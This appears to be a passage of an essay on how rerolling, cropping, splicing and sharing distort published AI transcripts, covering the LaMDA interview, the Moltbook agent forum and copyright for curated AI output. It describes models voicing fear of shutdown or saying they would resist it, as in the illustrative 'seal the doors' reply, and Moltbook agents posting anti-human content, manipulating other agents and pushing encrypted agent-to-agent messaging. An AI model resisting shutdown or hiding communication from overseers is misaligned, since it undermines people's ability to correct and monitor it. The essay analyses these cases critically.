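| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
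| Total | 65 |

Gwern stresses that these are all upper bounds, because the choices are partly predictable. Some entries are also slightly off (one choice among 1,000 is nearly 10 bits), but this hardly matters at this level of precision. The entry for the ratings is harder to defend. It takes the logarithm of the number of ratings, as if Gwern had made a single choice among 9,000 things, whereas 9,000 separate judgements could carry thousands of bits. But Gwern made those judgements once and uses them for every image, so it isn't clear how many of those bits to count towards this one.

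The entry for choosing is more reliable. Picking one of four replies carries at most 2 bits of selection, so five rounds carry at most 10 bits and ten rounds at most 20. By the formula for the shift, those choices moved the output by at most about 5 bits over five rounds and 9 bits over ten.

Gwern estimates that a careless blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, contains less than 10 bits. The eye in the jar therefore contains about six times as much information, but it took nearly 100 times as much work. Gwern attributes this inefficiency to the model. Many of the rejected images had mangled hands or missed the point. Anyone would have rejected those, so the rejections reveal almost nothing about what a particular person wants. Gwern estimates that a perfect model could have reached the same picture without a prompt, in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing the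 best of four images.

The same distinction applies to text. In 2020, people choosing among GPT-3's continuations spent much of their effort throwing out nonsense. An explorer using a current model rarely has to do this, so the same number of rerolls probably reflects more of their taste.

Gwern also suggests that people will find an image more satisfying the more bits its maker has added, and proposes testing this by showing people versions from different stages of the work. The idea is reasonable but not yet confirmed.

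### Ratios, and intent per word

The AI researcher Kory Mathewson has suggested a simpler figure called the cherry pick ratio, the number of useful samples divided by the total number of samples. If someone generates 40 replies and finds 10 worth using, the ratio is 0.25. Readers can see from it how often the model produces anything good.

But the ratio is a poor measure of how much the choosing shaped the text. An explorer who picks one reply from four has a ratio of 0.25 and has supplied at most 2 bits. Someone who does this ten times in a row, continuing from each pick, has the same ratio but has supplied up to 20 bits. Their early picks also changed what the model wrote later, which the ratio doesn't measure either. Someone who generates 40 separate replies to one question and publishes the best ten also has a ratio of 0.25, but has chosen one of about 850 million possible sets, which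 is up to 30 bits. The ratio also depends on which replies the explorer considers useful, and an explorer may find ten replies useful but publish only the strangest.

Max Kreminski's essay *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* considers the question from the reader's side. Kreminski treats writing as a series of decisions. Someone who writes 1,500 words unaided makes at least roughly 1,500 decisions, and usually more, because they also choose characters, arguments and tone. For most of history, a long text was therefore reliable evidence that somebody had made many decisions. It no longer is when a writer can turn a one-sentence request into a complete story. The writer still has an intention, but it is spread thinly over the text, and the model fills the gaps with probable choices.

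In Kreminski's view, this explains several complaints. Texts by different people come out alike because the same model made most of the decisions. Writers feel little ownership of the text. Readers call it soulless. That baffles users who discarded dozens of outputs before accepting one, but readers can't see from the text how much deciding was involved.

In the 40-choice example, 120 bits of selection over 3,000 words comes to 0.04 bits per word, compared with about six for ordinary typing. Choosing every 20 words, still among eight samples, would raise the figure to 0.15.

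This arguably undervalues the explorer, who has read every published word and could have rejected any passage. But the explorer accepts or rejects each passage as a whole. Keeping a paragraph for its last line means keeping the other five lines too, and a reader can't tell which of them the explorer cared about. Kreminski doesn't think the thinness is inevitable. A tool that makes writers consider more decisions per word than they would alone could have the opposite effect, an "abundance of the author".

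### Comparing chosen with unchosen output

These measures all describe the selection process, and only experiments can show whether readers notice any difference. The clearest experiments are several years old.

In 2020, critics accused *The Economist* of printing only the funniest and most coherent replies from its interview with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Köbis and Mossink (2020) mention the episode in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* and test how much such selection matters. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. They jointly picked the best continuation for one group of participants and took one at random from the same set for the other group.

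Then 185 participants each saw ten pairs of poems, one human and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for telling which was which. On average they were right in 6.55 rounds out of ten with random GPT-2 poems and 5.37 with chosen ones, and the latter was not reliably better than guessing. Selection had a smaller effect on a separate group of 384, who said which poem they preferred. They picked the human poem 6.69 times out of ten against random GPT-2 poems and 6.23 times against chosen ones.

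Selection therefore did more to disguise the poems' machine origin than to make readers like them more. It took little effort, since it involved only one choice per poem, with no branching and no rerolling beyond the first batch.

Kyoto University's *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022) describes a similar comparison that its researchers ran with haiku. They took 20 haiku by people from a traditional almanac and 40 by a program from Hokkaido University. Half of the program's haiku were chosen at random, and the other half were ones that three judges had rated highly. When 385 other people scored all 60 for beauty, the judges' favourites came first, and the random machine haiku tied with the human ones. Participants couldn't tell the human haiku from the machine ones, and they gave lower scores to those they believed a machine had written.

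Kyoto University's English announcement, *Basho in the machine* (2022), quotes the researchers as saying that AI is now "collaborating with humans to produce more creative works". The humans in this collaboration only scored finished poems. The comparison with human haiku was also uneven, because those came straight from the almanac without a similar round of judging by the same three people. The judges and most of the participants were amateurs, so they may have liked the same things. Experienced haiku poets might have picked and preferred quite different poems.

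In most of the more recent experiments, a program does the choosing, so researchers can vary the chooser. *MIRAI* (2026) compared three sets of generated research ideas. A language model picked the first set, a system called MIRAI picked the second by its own score, and the third was unselected. The language model and MIRAI then judged the sets. Both clearly preferred the language model's picks to the unselected ideas. MIRAI did so in 79% of comparisons, so a judge other than the chooser could detect part of the improvement. But each judge preferred its own picks to the other's. The language model favored its own in 62% of comparisons and MIRAI's in 22%, with the rest tied, and MIRAI favored its own in 96.3%.

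Two selection rules can make the same number of choices from the same samples and still rarely agree. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared two rules for picking the most human of 20 generated replies. One rule picked the reply closest in meaning to a real person's reply. The other used a classifier trained to tell human replies from generated ones. The rules picked the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. Each choice carried up to 4.3 bits under either rule, but the rules used different standards for "more human".

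Some selection achieves very little. For a competition in writing critical questions about an argument, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) used a small model to write eight questions and a second model to choose three. Random selection gave useful questions 55.9% of the time, and the second model improved on that by 3.4 percentage points. There are 56 ways to choose three questions from eight, so the choice carried up to 5.8 bits, but most of those bits evidently had nothing to do with usefulness.

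Choosing among samples may also matter less for passing as human than it did with GPT-2. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers judged poems by established poets and by a model that had been through a long poetry workshop. The researchers drew the model's poems at random. Readers took the model's poems for human work 52% of the time, against 54% for the poets' work. With 150 judgements of each kind, the true figures could easily be several points higher or lower. The study also included no hand-picked poems, so it can't show what picking would have added. The people running the workshop had presumably shaped the model's style, but they did so before it wrote these poems, so a count of discarded samples wouldn't measure their influence.

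### Why bits don't measure importance

Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality, and this applies equally to selection. Suppose a model is asked what it would do if its developer decided to shut it down. One sample begins "I would accept the decision" and the other "I would try to prevent it". Choosing between them carries at most one bit but determines what the whole transcript says. The explorer might then make 40 more choices among eight samples each, all about rhythm and imagery, and add as many as 120 bits without changing the answer.

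The model's thousands of bits are no better as a measure of its contribution, because a large share of them encode details that no reader would miss, such as whether a sentence begins with "But" or "However". Gwern makes the same point about pictures, where the exact squiggles in a background take a lot of information to store but convey nothing to the viewer.

Selection contributes more when the chosen reply is rarer. If a model threatens its user once in 1,000 samples, someone who rerolls until it does so has shifted the output by about 10 bits, as much information as two typed words. That selection may be the only reason anyone reads the transcript.

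## Cutting, splicing and screenshotting

Rerolling and branching determine what a session contains, but most readers see only an excerpt, often a screenshot of one or two exchanges. An excerpt can mislead them even if the explorer accepted the first reply every time.

Besides the system prompt, an excerpt normally leaves out most of the earlier turns, so readers can't tell whether the model is answering plainly or still playing a part the user gave it earlier. Many chat products also store notes about a user and add them to the context of later chats. Someone who has spent months discussing machine consciousness with a model may open a new chat, ask an innocent question and get a reply about awakening. Readers couldn't tell why even from the complete new chat. Excerpts also leave out failed attempts, including whole conversations that led nowhere, and the order and timing of exchanges. Two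 exchanges printed next to each other may have taken place a minute or a week apart.

### Five operations

An explorer can change the apparent meaning of a reply without changing a word. Suppose a user asks a chat model whether it would resist a shutdown, and it says it wouldn't. The user then asks for an answer in the voice of the ship's computer from a story they are writing together, and the model replies, "Yes. I would seal the doors first." Finally, the user asks which answer the model meant, and it says, "The first one."

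| Operation | What the explorer does | How the reply about the doors now reads |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Publishes the second reply alone | As an unprompted threat |
| Omitting turns | Removes the first reply and the second question | As the model's answer about itself |
| Reordering | Swaps the first two exchanges | As the answer the model meant, because it now comes first |
| Joining sessions | Adds an exchange from a chat about lasagne, in which the user asked "Are you serious?" and the model replied "Completely" | As a threat that the model confirms |
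| Editing prompts | Changes "the ship's computer" to "you" | As the model's answer about itself |

These operations give an explorer a lot of freedom. A session of 40 exchanges contains 820 continuous stretches, so choosing where to crop carries at most 9.7 bits. Picking any ten exchanges carries up to 30 bits if they stay in order, and up to 51 if they can be rearranged. But the number of bits is again a poor guide to the damage, because in the table a single swap reverses the model's answer.

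The explorer need not intend any of this. Cutting two exchanges because they were dull can produce exactly the same text as cutting them because they were inconvenient.

### The LaMDA interview

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published an interview with LaMDA, the company's conversational language model. Lemoine believed that LaMDA might be sentient. In the interview, LaMDA describes itself as a person, reports a deep fear of being turned off and compares its soul to a star-gate.

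Lemoine and an unnamed collaborator had first circulated the interview inside Google. According to the section on method at the end of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), the text combines nine separate conversations, four that Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 and five that the collaborator held on 30 March. The two cut the material to a length that someone might enjoy reading in one sitting, and sometimes changed the order of exchanges. They also reworded some of their own questions, usually where they had joined two conversations, and marked each of these as edited. They didn't change LaMDA's wording, but when they had typed "continue" or "go on" to get more text, they sometimes combined the pieces into one reply. The document linked to the full conversations, so colleagues could check all of this.

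The note on Lemoine's public version is much shorter. It discloses that the interview took several sessions and that the editors changed prompts but never replies. It omits the number and dates of the conversations, the reordering, the cuts for length and the merged replies, and it doesn't link to the full conversations. Outsiders learned these details only after the internal document leaked to *The Washington Post*, as Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported.

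Lemoine and the collaborator talked to LaMDA on different days, so no three-way conversation took place, although near the start Lemoine tells LaMDA that the conversation will have a purpose "beyond just the three of us". The questioner changes eight times in the published text, and each change must be a join between separate conversations.

At least one join probably changed what a reply was about. The collaborator asks how LaMDA's view of the world differs from a human's, and LaMDA answers that it is "constantly flooded with everything that is around me". Two replies later, Lemoine asks whether it ever loses awareness of the world around it, and LaMDA says no. Lemoine's question reads as a follow-up to the remark about being flooded, but he asked it on 28 March, and LaMDA didn't make that remark until 30 March. He was most likely asking whether LaMDA loses awareness when it meditates, because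 just before the collaborator's questions he had been asking about its claim to meditate every day, and LaMDA returns to meditation in its next reply. The join made an answer about this implausible claim look like testimony about how a machine perceives the world, and readers of the public version had no way to tell.

The public note also leaves out a finding that Lemoine considered one of the most important, that LaMDA produced a somewhat different character in each conversation and only some traits stayed the same. In the internal document, Lemoine and the collaborator wondered whether to ask about the sentience of each character separately. The interview, assembled from nine conversations, presents one speaker with one set of memories and feelings, and part of that consistency comes from the editing.

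### Changing only the question

The editors marked 18 of their roughly 115 questions and remarks as edited. The mark shows where they changed something but not what they originally typed.

In one edited prompt, Lemoine asks whether LaMDA would like "more people at Google to know that you're sentient". LaMDA replies, "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." The "Absolutely" answers a question that nobody outside Google has seen. If Lemoine had originally proposed that they make a case for LaMDA's sentience together, LaMDA was agreeing to take part in a task. If he had only asked what LaMDA wanted people to know, LaMDA raised the subject of being a person unprompted, which would be more striking than the published exchange. The edit might therefore have strengthened or weakened Lemoine's case, but the second sentence of the reply is LaMDA's own either way.

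Shorter answers depend even more on the question. Another edited prompt asks whether LaMDA has an inner contemplative life, and LaMDA's reply begins "Yes, I do." The original question may have mentioned contemplation, or the edit may have added it.

Editing doesn't explain everything in the interview, however. LaMDA mentions its fear of being turned off in reply to a plain question about what it is afraid of, and that question has no edit mark. Lemoine introduces the comparison with death in the next question, also unedited, and LaMDA agrees. But elsewhere in the interview, Lemoine tells LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person. If he said that first, LaMDA's context already contained a clear hint about what sort of answer would help when it wrote about its fear. Because the editors moved exchanges around, nobody can tell from the published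 order whether he did.

Lemoine doesn't seem to have been trying to deceive anyone, since he gave colleagues a detailed account and the raw material. Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. That is evidence more about the people than about the model, because others may have had very similar replies and thought little of them. Measuring how readily LaMDA called itself a person would require a count of how often it did so when nobody had suggested the idea, and an edited interview can't provide that count.

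### A forum known by its screenshots

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, which humans were meant only to watch. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act without a person typing each request. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program that prompts them at intervals to read the forum and perhaps post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots that showed agents debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and calling for the end of humanity. Most people who heard about Moltbook knew it from these screenshots.

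Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist, according to 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI*. Misleading screenshots fooled experts too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, but Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake.

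People used "fake" to mean several things. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a post that doesn't exist by editing the text of a web page in their own browser, without using a model. A post can also exist on Moltbook but have been written by a person. A *Wired* reporter found it easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that, for a time, people could also post under the name of someone else's agent because the site had left its database open.

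An agent may also write a post itself because its owner told it to, which is much harder to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) describes a popular agent called Eudaemon_0 that alarmed human onlookers by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents. Its own user had made the app it recommended. The essay treats this as excessive loyalty, perhaps with some direct puppeteering, rather than rebellion. A screenshot of the campaign would look the same whether the agent was loyal, puppeteered or rebelling.

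Even an unsupervised agent has instructions that forum readers can't see. Each OpenClaw agent has a file that sets its personality, and Moltbook supplied another that suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Whoever sets up an agent writes part of the context for its posts. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, an industry expert, who told *MIT Technology Review* that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction". That goes too far, because an owner who leaves an agent running unsupervised hasn't directed what it posts.

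### How common the alarming posts were

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents from the forum's first nine days. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones (9.92%) by searching for keywords. Keyword searches miss some posts and wrongly count others, and the researchers add that the anti-human posts were often satire. Still, someone reading 50 random posts would have had only about a one in five chance of seeing any anti-human ones.

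In the same study, the audience seems to have favoured the alarming material. Posts that the researchers classed as attacks, mostly attempts to manipulate other agents, had a mean score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. The researchers conclude that the forum's ranking system amplified such content.

But the scores are unreliable. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Another post explained a flaw in the vote counting and supplied code to exploit it. The four highest-scoring posts had 2.8 million upvotes between them. The researchers' detector flagged 15,915 items in total, so those four must have received more than half of all upvotes on attack posts. Three of the four came from accounts in a group of four that wrote 32% of the comments Li analysed. When several of the group commented on the same post, their comments were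 typically 12 seconds apart. Whoever ran these accounts was probably faking popularity, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents or people preferred.

### Testing the study of timing

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents with a human behind them. The method relies on OpenClaw's wake-up cycle, which Moltbook's instructions set to at least four hours. An agent that nobody disturbs should post at fairly regular times, and a person who steps in to prompt it should break the rhythm. For every author with five or more posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

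$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean interval between posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the intervals. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. About 18% of authors, 9,838 in all, had enough posts to classify. Of these, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first author to raise each of six viral themes: consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion, hostility to humans, secret languages and talk of "my human". Three of these authors posted irregularly, one fell in between and two had too few posts to classify. No theme came from a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work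 of humans.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because only four of the originators could be classified. If 15.3% of authors are regular, four authors picked at random would include no regular one about 51% of the time ($0.847^4$). The result would be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who starts a viral theme.

Irregular timing is also weak evidence of a human hand, because an agent decides at each waking whether to post at all. If it posts with probability $p$ each time it wakes, and it wakes exactly on schedule, its score is

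$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

It therefore scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts at one in five of its wakings scores 0.89 with no human involved. Interruptions raise the score further. An agent that posted 20 times, always four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced. Closing a laptop for a weekend could cause such a gap, and so could the forum's shutdown at the start of February, if the calculation included it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an owner can write posts by hand and schedule them at fixed intervals, as Li acknowledges.

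Li looked for independent support in two other signals. One was the content of the posts, such as promotional language, and the other was the profile of each agent's owner on Twitter. Li expected both to go with irregular timing, but neither did to any measurable degree. Li's explanation is that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement. It seems at least as likely that one or more of them doesn't capture human involvement at all. (Li did find some clusters of identical spam whose authors were all irregular, so the timing measure may work better for spammers than for prophets.)

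Li's main validation is the shutdown that followed the discovery of the open database. The site reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. According to one passage in the study, irregular agents came back first and made up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours. According to another, regular agents came back first because they didn't need to be reconnected. The second passage contradicts both the first and the account of the reset. Li also takes the fall in anti-human posts after the restart, from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%, as a sign that they needed human effort. But all six themes became less common. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than three of the themes that Li attributes to people. Li explains that decline by a disruption to the forum's own suggestions.

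Other evidence also makes it likely that people influenced the forum's posts overall. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, although agents don't sleep. Li reports that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. But it's usually unclear whether a person influenced a particular post. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the person whose agent founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept", but Li's timing measure suggests human prompting. Resolving this would take more than a screenshot, such as the agent's full log.

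### Sharing as a second selection

After an explorer publishes something, the audience selects further. People who get a dull reply rarely post it, and people who see a hundred screenshots share the strangest. This can badly distort people's impression of the model even if nobody rerolls, edits or lies.

Picking the most alarming post out of 137,485 applies up to 17 bits of selection, nearly as much as choosing one of eight samples six times in a row. No one has to read all the posts, because thousands of people each make a small part of the choice.

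Small preferences compound quickly when posts are shared repeatedly. Suppose 0.47% of posts are anti-human, as on Moltbook, and people are five times as likely to share an anti-human post as any other (an invented figure). Anti-human posts would make up 2.3% of those in circulation after one round of sharing, 11% after two, 37% after three and 75% after four. Someone who saw only the posts from the fourth round would reasonably conclude that the forum's agents hate people.

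Explorers can't correct for this by reporting honestly. Suppose a million people ask a model the same question, and one reply in 100,000 is bizarre. About ten people will get a bizarre reply on their first try, and each can truthfully say they didn't reroll. For a reader who sees one of those screenshots, the relevant sample count is closer to a million than to one.

This kind of selection also affected the LaMDA interview. Hundreds of people at Google had talked to the model, but the conversations that became famous were those of an engineer who became convinced that it was sentient.

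### What a share link shows

Chat companies let users share conversations by link instead of by screenshot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* introduced links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method" of sharing screenshots. A link opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own site, which is harder to fake than an image.

A link to a whole ChatGPT conversation shows everything up to the moment of sharing, in order, which protects readers against missing or reordered turns and joined sessions. It also protects them against edits like Lemoine's, because a user who rewrites a question in the chat window gets a new reply to the new wording.

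Users can still crop a conversation. OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, explains that they can share a single response without the rest of the chat. A link to the whole chat can also leave out later messages, which on personal accounts stay private unless the user updates the link. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes the same rule for Claude. The user in the ship's computer story could share the chat after the reply about the doors and then ask which answer the model meant, and the link would not show that exchange.

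Public links to Claude chats also leave out any files the user attached. If someone attaches a character description and asks Claude to follow it, readers see the character without the description. Anthropic explains on a separate page that people invited by email see Claude's replies but not the raw data from other programs that those replies are based on. OpenAI's page lists messages, supported images and uploaded files among the things a shared conversation can include, but not saved memories or the user's standing instructions.

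None of these help pages mentions rerolled replies or earlier versions of a prompt. Nor do they explain how a reader who opens a link could find out whether a reply was the first or the fifteenth, or how many wordings of the question the user tried before it.

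## Whether choosing makes the explorer an author

Suppose an explorer types one line, then picks one of eight continuations from a base model 200 times in a row. If each passage is about 75 words long, the result is an essay of 15,000 words, of which the explorer wrote perhaps ten. People who disagree about whether the explorer is its author often mean different things by "author". With most texts the differences don't show, because one person fits every meaning. A newspaper columnist writes the sentences, decides what they claim, believes them and receives the complaints about them. When a model writes and a person chooses, these roles no longer all belong to one person.

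### Four meanings of "author"

In the plainest sense, an author is whoever produced the words. Apart from the opening line, that is the model.

An author can also be whoever determined what the text is about, what it claims and how it feels to read. The explorer has a real claim to authorship in this sense, because each choice ruled out seven other directions and the model wrote everything afterwards with the chosen passage in its context. But the explorer could only pick from what the model generated, and had to take each passage whole. If the essay is gloomy and set in a lighthouse, the explorer may have determined the mood by repeatedly choosing gloomy passages without caring about the setting, which the model would then have determined.

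Sometimes people want to know who endorses a text. Readers of an opinion piece assume that its author believes it. An explorer who publishes an essay under their own name without comment invites the same assumption, but people keep passages for many reasons besides thinking them true. In the hidden note to "Language Ex Machina", Janus vouches that the text makes sense, but not that all of it is true. The model is even less likely to endorse the text, because it also wrote the 1,400 rejected passages, some of which may have argued the opposite.

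The explorer is responsible for a text that libels a person or misleads its readers, because the explorer read it and decided to publish it. One reader of "Language Ex Machina" complained to Janus that the text's falsehoods were now "poisoning the web". A model's developer may share the blame for some harms, but it didn't pick the passages or post them.

Most arguments about explorers concern who determined the content, which is also the hardest of these things to find out.

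### Another explorer, another model

One test is whether another explorer, using the same model and opening line, would have got something similar, such as the same idea or mood. The test can't require the same sentences, because even the same explorer would almost never get those twice.

Suppose the essay argues that memory is a form of debt. The explorer makes ten essays from the same opening line, and ten other explorers make one each. A program makes ten more by picking continuations at random. If the idea appears in eight of the explorer's essays, two of the other explorers' and one of the program's (invented figures), it depends heavily on who is choosing. If it appears in eight or nine of each ten, almost anybody would have got it from the model.

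A second test is whether this explorer would have got the idea from another model. If memory-as-debt also comes up when the explorer uses a model from a different company, the idea probably came from the explorer. Combining the two tests gives four possible results.

| | This explorer gets it from other models too | This explorer gets it only from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Other explorers get it from this model | It is a commonplace, or the opening line suggested it | It comes mainly from the model |
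| Other explorers don't get it from this model | It comes mainly from the explorer | It took both of them |

When recent models offer a metaphor for time, it is usually a river. That metaphor is common, so the person who chose the passage contributed little to an essay that uses it. The operating manual for the "Loom of Time" probably came from both Janus and the model, since it depended on Janus's earlier choices but Janus wasn't looking for a manual.

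Nobody seems to have run these tests on a published transcript, and it may be too late to run them cleanly on older texts. Newer models have probably trained on Janus's published essays, so they might now produce Janus's ideas for anyone. The tests also won't give a single answer about who the author is, because the answer can differ for each feature of a text.

### "Very much due to me"

Janus thinks choosing was enough to make them an author. In a reply to a reader, Janus described the content of "Language Ex Machina" as "very much due to me", despite having typed little of it. Janus recognised nearly all the ideas as their own, or as too similar to their own to be a coincidence, although Janus had never explained those ideas to the model.

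The similarity between the essay and Janus's later writing seems to support this, but the influence ran in both directions. Janus also says that generating the text helped them form and express many of the ideas they later published. They single out one idea, which the essay calls "quantum poetics", as new to them. It compares a model's random draws to measurements in quantum physics, since each draw settles something the text had left open. Janus had already thought of this as a source of complexity in a model's text, but first saw it applied to the physical world in the output. Without notes from before the session, a reader can't tell which ideas Janus was looking for and which ones they adopted on seeing them.

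The reader Janus was replying to had gone almost as far, calling the human the "primary engine for most of the art in the essay". This reader thinks of creativity as proposing ideas and then criticising them. A person had supplied the first proposal by deciding what the essay would start from, and the criticism by deciding which continuations were good enough to keep. But this account leaves out the later proposals, which all came from the model. Most people would still call an essay the pupil's even if a teacher had greatly influenced it by sending it back 200 times with the comment "not yet".

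The reader who saw nothing worth selecting in the raw output denied that curation had given it any meaning: "Curated babble is still babble." The invented quotations and dead links left this reader no reason to believe the rest. When a defender answered that several intelligent people had found the essay profound, the reader replied that intelligent people have believed all sorts of crazy things. Three years later, the reader still stood by everything they had said.

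The critic underestimates what choosing can do. A sequence of passages can make a point that none of them makes alone, just as a collage can with its scraps. The complaint is also mostly about quality. Even if the essay is nonsense, Janus picked each passage for a purpose.

But the critic also compared the essay to a Rorschach blot, which is a more serious problem for Janus's claim. Readers can find their own ideas in vague, suggestive prose, and nobody read this text more closely than Janus. Some of the resemblance to Janus's thinking might therefore come from how Janus read it. A fairly easy way to check would be to have people who don't know Janus's work write down, without conferring, what selected passages claim. If their summaries agree with one another and with Janus's later essays, the ideas are in the text.

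### Editors, photographers and interviewers

An editor shapes a text without writing it, and a forceful one can change what a book is about. But a manuscript's writer meant something by it and can refuse the changes, whereas a model continues from whichever passage the explorer keeps. An editor also usually works on a finished draft, so cutting chapter two doesn't produce a different chapter three, while in branching, the explorer's choice of passage changes what the model generates next.

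A closer comparison is with photographers, who often take hundreds of pictures to get one, and few people doubt that the one they print is theirs. But if the subject is a monument, it was there before the photographer arrived and appears in the rejected pictures too, whereas an explorer's rejected continuations may contain different people, arguments and endings. The continuation an explorer keeps also affects what the model generates next, while keeping a picture doesn't change the scene.

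A model may give eight different answers to the same question, and an explorer who prints only one of them is partly responsible for what it says. Many published transcripts look like interviews, and interviewers also choose what to ask and what to print. But nobody credits interviewers with the answers, because the people they interview have opinions that outlast the conversation and can complain about being misquoted. A politician asked the same question eight times will probably give the same answer each time.

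### What copyright law makes of choosing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't make a user the author of the output, at least with current technology. A prompt conveys an idea, which nobody can own, and the system determines how to express it. Revising the prompt and trying again, which the Office compares to "re-rolling" dice, gives the user more outputs to pick from but no more control over any of them. The hours spent don't count either, because American copyright rewards originality rather than hard work.

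Some commenters had argued for "authorship by adoption", the theory that accepting an unplanned result can make it one's own. The theory goes back to a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, in which the judges remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting to a painter who dabs at a canvas until the picture looks right. The Authors Guild preferred to compare repeated prompting to a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, argued that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one doesn't become its painter.

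The Office sided with the sceptics and held that picking one output from several isn't a creative act in itself. The gallery comparison works well for a single rerolled reply, but less well for an essay that took 200 choices, because the pictures in a gallery don't change according to what the visitor picked earlier.

Under American law, however, a person who creatively selects and arranges several outputs can own the arrangement without owning the outputs. The Copyright Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney. It registered the human-written text and the arrangement of the text and images, but not the images themselves. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, Elisa Shupe won a similar registration in April 2024 for a novel she created with ChatGPT. The registration covers only her "selection,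 coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text. According to the blog Digital Scholarship, nobody may copy the book without permission, but in theory someone could rearrange its sentences and publish them as a different book.

This principle predates language models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites a ruling on a book whose words supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings". The court held that copyright could cover the book only if people had selected and arranged the revelations. ChatGPT's sentences have much the same legal status.

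The 200-choice essay has enough pieces to qualify as a compilation, since the U.S. Copyright Office generally refuses only compilations of two or three elements. But the explorer didn't arrange the pieces in the usual sense, because the model wrote each passage as a continuation of the one before. The closest example in the Office's report is a Midjourney tool that regenerates part of an image and keeps the rest, which resembles keeping the start of a text and resampling what follows. The Office accepts that such tools can give users control over individual elements, and decides case by case whether the result is original enough.

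### The case of the 624 prompts

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a state art competition. He reported entering at least 624 prompts, and then edited the picture with other software. The Copyright Office offered to register his own contributions if he disclaimed the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen refused and sued, so a court may soon say more about whether this kind of work makes someone an author.

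In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It answers the clap-of-thunder argument by reading the 1951 ruling as letting engravers claim their own mistakes, but not letting anyone claim someone else's work. The brief presents one side's case. It doesn't oppose AI-assisted work in general, and the government says the Office has registered thousands of works created using AI.

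The government argues that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Each time, he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. This argument would be much weaker against an explorer who branches, because each accepted passage affects the next ones. If the government describes the process correctly, the explorer has more influence over later passages than Allen had over his next image, but still doesn't write them.

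*Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the case was still pending and that both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted copyright for a picture that he said his AI system had made entirely on its own. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, the Court's refusal leaves open how much a person has to contribute to a work to get copyright. Some American legal scholars think very little should be enough, because the Supreme Court has called the required level of creativity "extremely low".

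Choosing may carry more weight in other countries. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as factors to consider. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man was the author of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion. It treated his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments as evidence of personal expression, though the ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

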